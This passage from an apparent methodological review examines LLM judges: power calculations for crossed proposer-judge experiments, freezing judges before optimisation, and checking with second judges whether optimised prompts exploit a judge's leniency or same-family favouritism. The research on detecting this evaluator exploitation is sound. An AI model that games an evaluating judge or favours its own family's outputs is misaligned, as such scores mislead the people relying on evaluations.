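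An effect this small needs a great deal of data. On each answer, an edit can correct a verdict (+1), break one (−1) or leave its correctness unchanged (0). If it changes correctness on 20% of answers, the variance per answer is about 0.20. With four independent gains the variances add up, and detecting 2 points at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 15,700

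answers per cell, or nearly 63,000 in all. With 75 answers per cell, the size of the test set that Zeng and colleagues used, the family effect would have to be about 29 points to give the same chance of detection.

Using the same answers in all four cells requires far fewer labels, because each judge's unedited verdicts cancel out and only the differences between its two edited versions affect the result. If each judge's two versions differ in correctness on 10% of answers, and the differences for one judge are unrelated to those for the other, about 3,900 labelled answers are enough.

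More answers can't make up for too few editing runs, because a proposer that starts again with the same judge will write a different rubric, which may be better or worse. If the true gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting the effect takes about 32 runs per cell, even if the developer measures each gain perfectly. The result would also apply only to these two families, and a general claim about related proposers would require testing several more families.

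The answers should come from models outside both families, so that a preference for related answers isn't mistaken for a better understanding of the judge. A separate set of answers from A and B could show whether related proposers also increase favouritism towards answers from the same family.

No published experiment appears to fill all four cells. Yue and colleagues used one proposer for judges from several families, which fills one row. Guo and colleagues had each model rewrite documents only for agents built on the same model, which fills the diagonal.

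Li and colleagues come closest to filling a column with their comparison of Muse, Opus and Kimi as proposers. They also compare GPT-5.6 and Muse as judges, but without varying the proposer, so the two experiments together don't form a crossed design.

Having Muse edit rubrics for a GPT judge that grades another company's writing would help explain why Muse did poorly as a proposer. If it did poorly there too, a general lack of ability would be the more likely explanation. If it did as well as Kimi, a blind spot for its own family's prose would become more plausible. The original study measured the gap between human and model text, not agreement with human ratings, so a full crossed experiment would need a different measure.

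### Freezing the judge before using it

If a judge changes while a developer is optimising a system against it, a rising score can mean that the system has improved or that the judge has become more lenient. Freezing the judge's model, instructions and scoring code before optimisation starts removes the second possibility.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a Kimi K2.5 judge to help choose a model to add short moral reflections to about 51 million training documents. Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 sample reflections, and Claude Opus 4.6 then revised the judge's prompt about 50 times in close consultation with them. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, and the two agreed on about 80% of decisions to accept or reject a reflection. The researchers froze the judge before another agent optimised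 the candidate models' prompts against it, using new documents.

The 0.18 rise in kappa is promising but uncertain, because running the same prompt again could change kappa by about 0.13. The researchers held out a quarter of the documents, but they also added and discussed reviews while the prompt was changing, and they describe the calibration figures as illustrative. To avoid reacting to noise, they tested one change at a time and ignored small movements. They also rejected edits that led to the right score for the wrong reason, which a purely numerical acceptance rule would have kept.

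The published figures also allow a rough estimate of a baseline, the agreement a judge would reach by always giving the same verdict. Agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.55 imply chance agreement of about 56%. If the calibrated judge and the reviewers accepted reflections equally often, a judge that always gave the more common verdict would agree with the reviewers about two-thirds of the time. The calibrated judge's agreement is about 13 points higher.

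Favouritism towards models from the same developer is unlikely to have affected the choice, because none of the four finalists came from Kimi's developer. They came from Alibaba, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Zhipu. The frozen judge accepted 95.4% of the reflections by Alibaba's Qwen model and between 88.8% and 93.4% of those by each of the other three. But each finalist's prompt had already gone through up to about ten revisions against this judge, so new human reviews of the finalists' reflections would test quality better than the judge's acceptance rate.

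Freezing a judge doesn't prevent a system from exploiting it, as the widening gaps between proxy and gold judges showed. A second judge can help detect exploitation, preferably by scoring the same outputs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) does this for a method that had used Llama 3.3 both to optimise prompts and to evaluate them. Judges from other families rescored stored outputs from ten of the method's prompts and ten of a rival's. The method had led by 0.18 points with Llama as the judge, and it led with every other judge too. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on Llama's preferences alone, though the judges could share a preference.

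The choice of training judge also seems to matter. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) optimised a prompt for ethical reasoning first against a judge from a related family and then against an unrelated one, and checked both versions with a judge from a third company. The gap between the main judge's assessment and the third judge's was 0.80 with the related training judge and 0.46 with the unrelated one for Claude Haiku's answers, and went from 0.57 to −0.21 for Grok's. The paper suggests that related judges read the rubric in a similar way, and that the first prompt had been optimised to satisfy that reading. It has no evidence from other kinds of task.

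A smaller gain with the second judge does not by itself prove exploitation. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tuned prompts for one judge and scored the answers with another. All four models tested gained both when the first judge was lenient and the second strict and when the order was reversed, but the gains were larger when the prompts were tuned for the lenient judge. For Qwen3 235B, the gain was 12.1 points with prompts tuned for the lenient judge and 5.8 points with prompts tuned for the strict one.

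### Controls in the main editing experiments

The table covers six experiments in which one model edited another model's evaluation procedure. A dash means the published results don't include the control. Yue and colleagues' naive skill is the closest to a sham edit, but their proposer still saw labelled cases when writing it.

| Control | Zeng and colleagues | Yue and colleagues | Pu and colleagues | Wahi, code quality | Li and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
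|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human-labelled test | Yes, but also used to pick judges | Fresh cases with benchmark labels | Yes | – | Authorship, not quality ratings | Partly |
| Constant baseline | – | Random choice is right 25% of the time | – | By accident | – | Kappa instead |
| Sham edit | – | Simpler skill only | – | – | – | – |
| Same edit, other judges | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
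| Family favour, before and after | No related answers | – | People wrote the answers | – | Muse against people only | No related finalists |
| Other kinds of task | Five rating axes | Yes | Three sets of answers | – | Stories and Wikipedia | – |
| Judge frozen before optimisation | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | – | Within each round | Yes |
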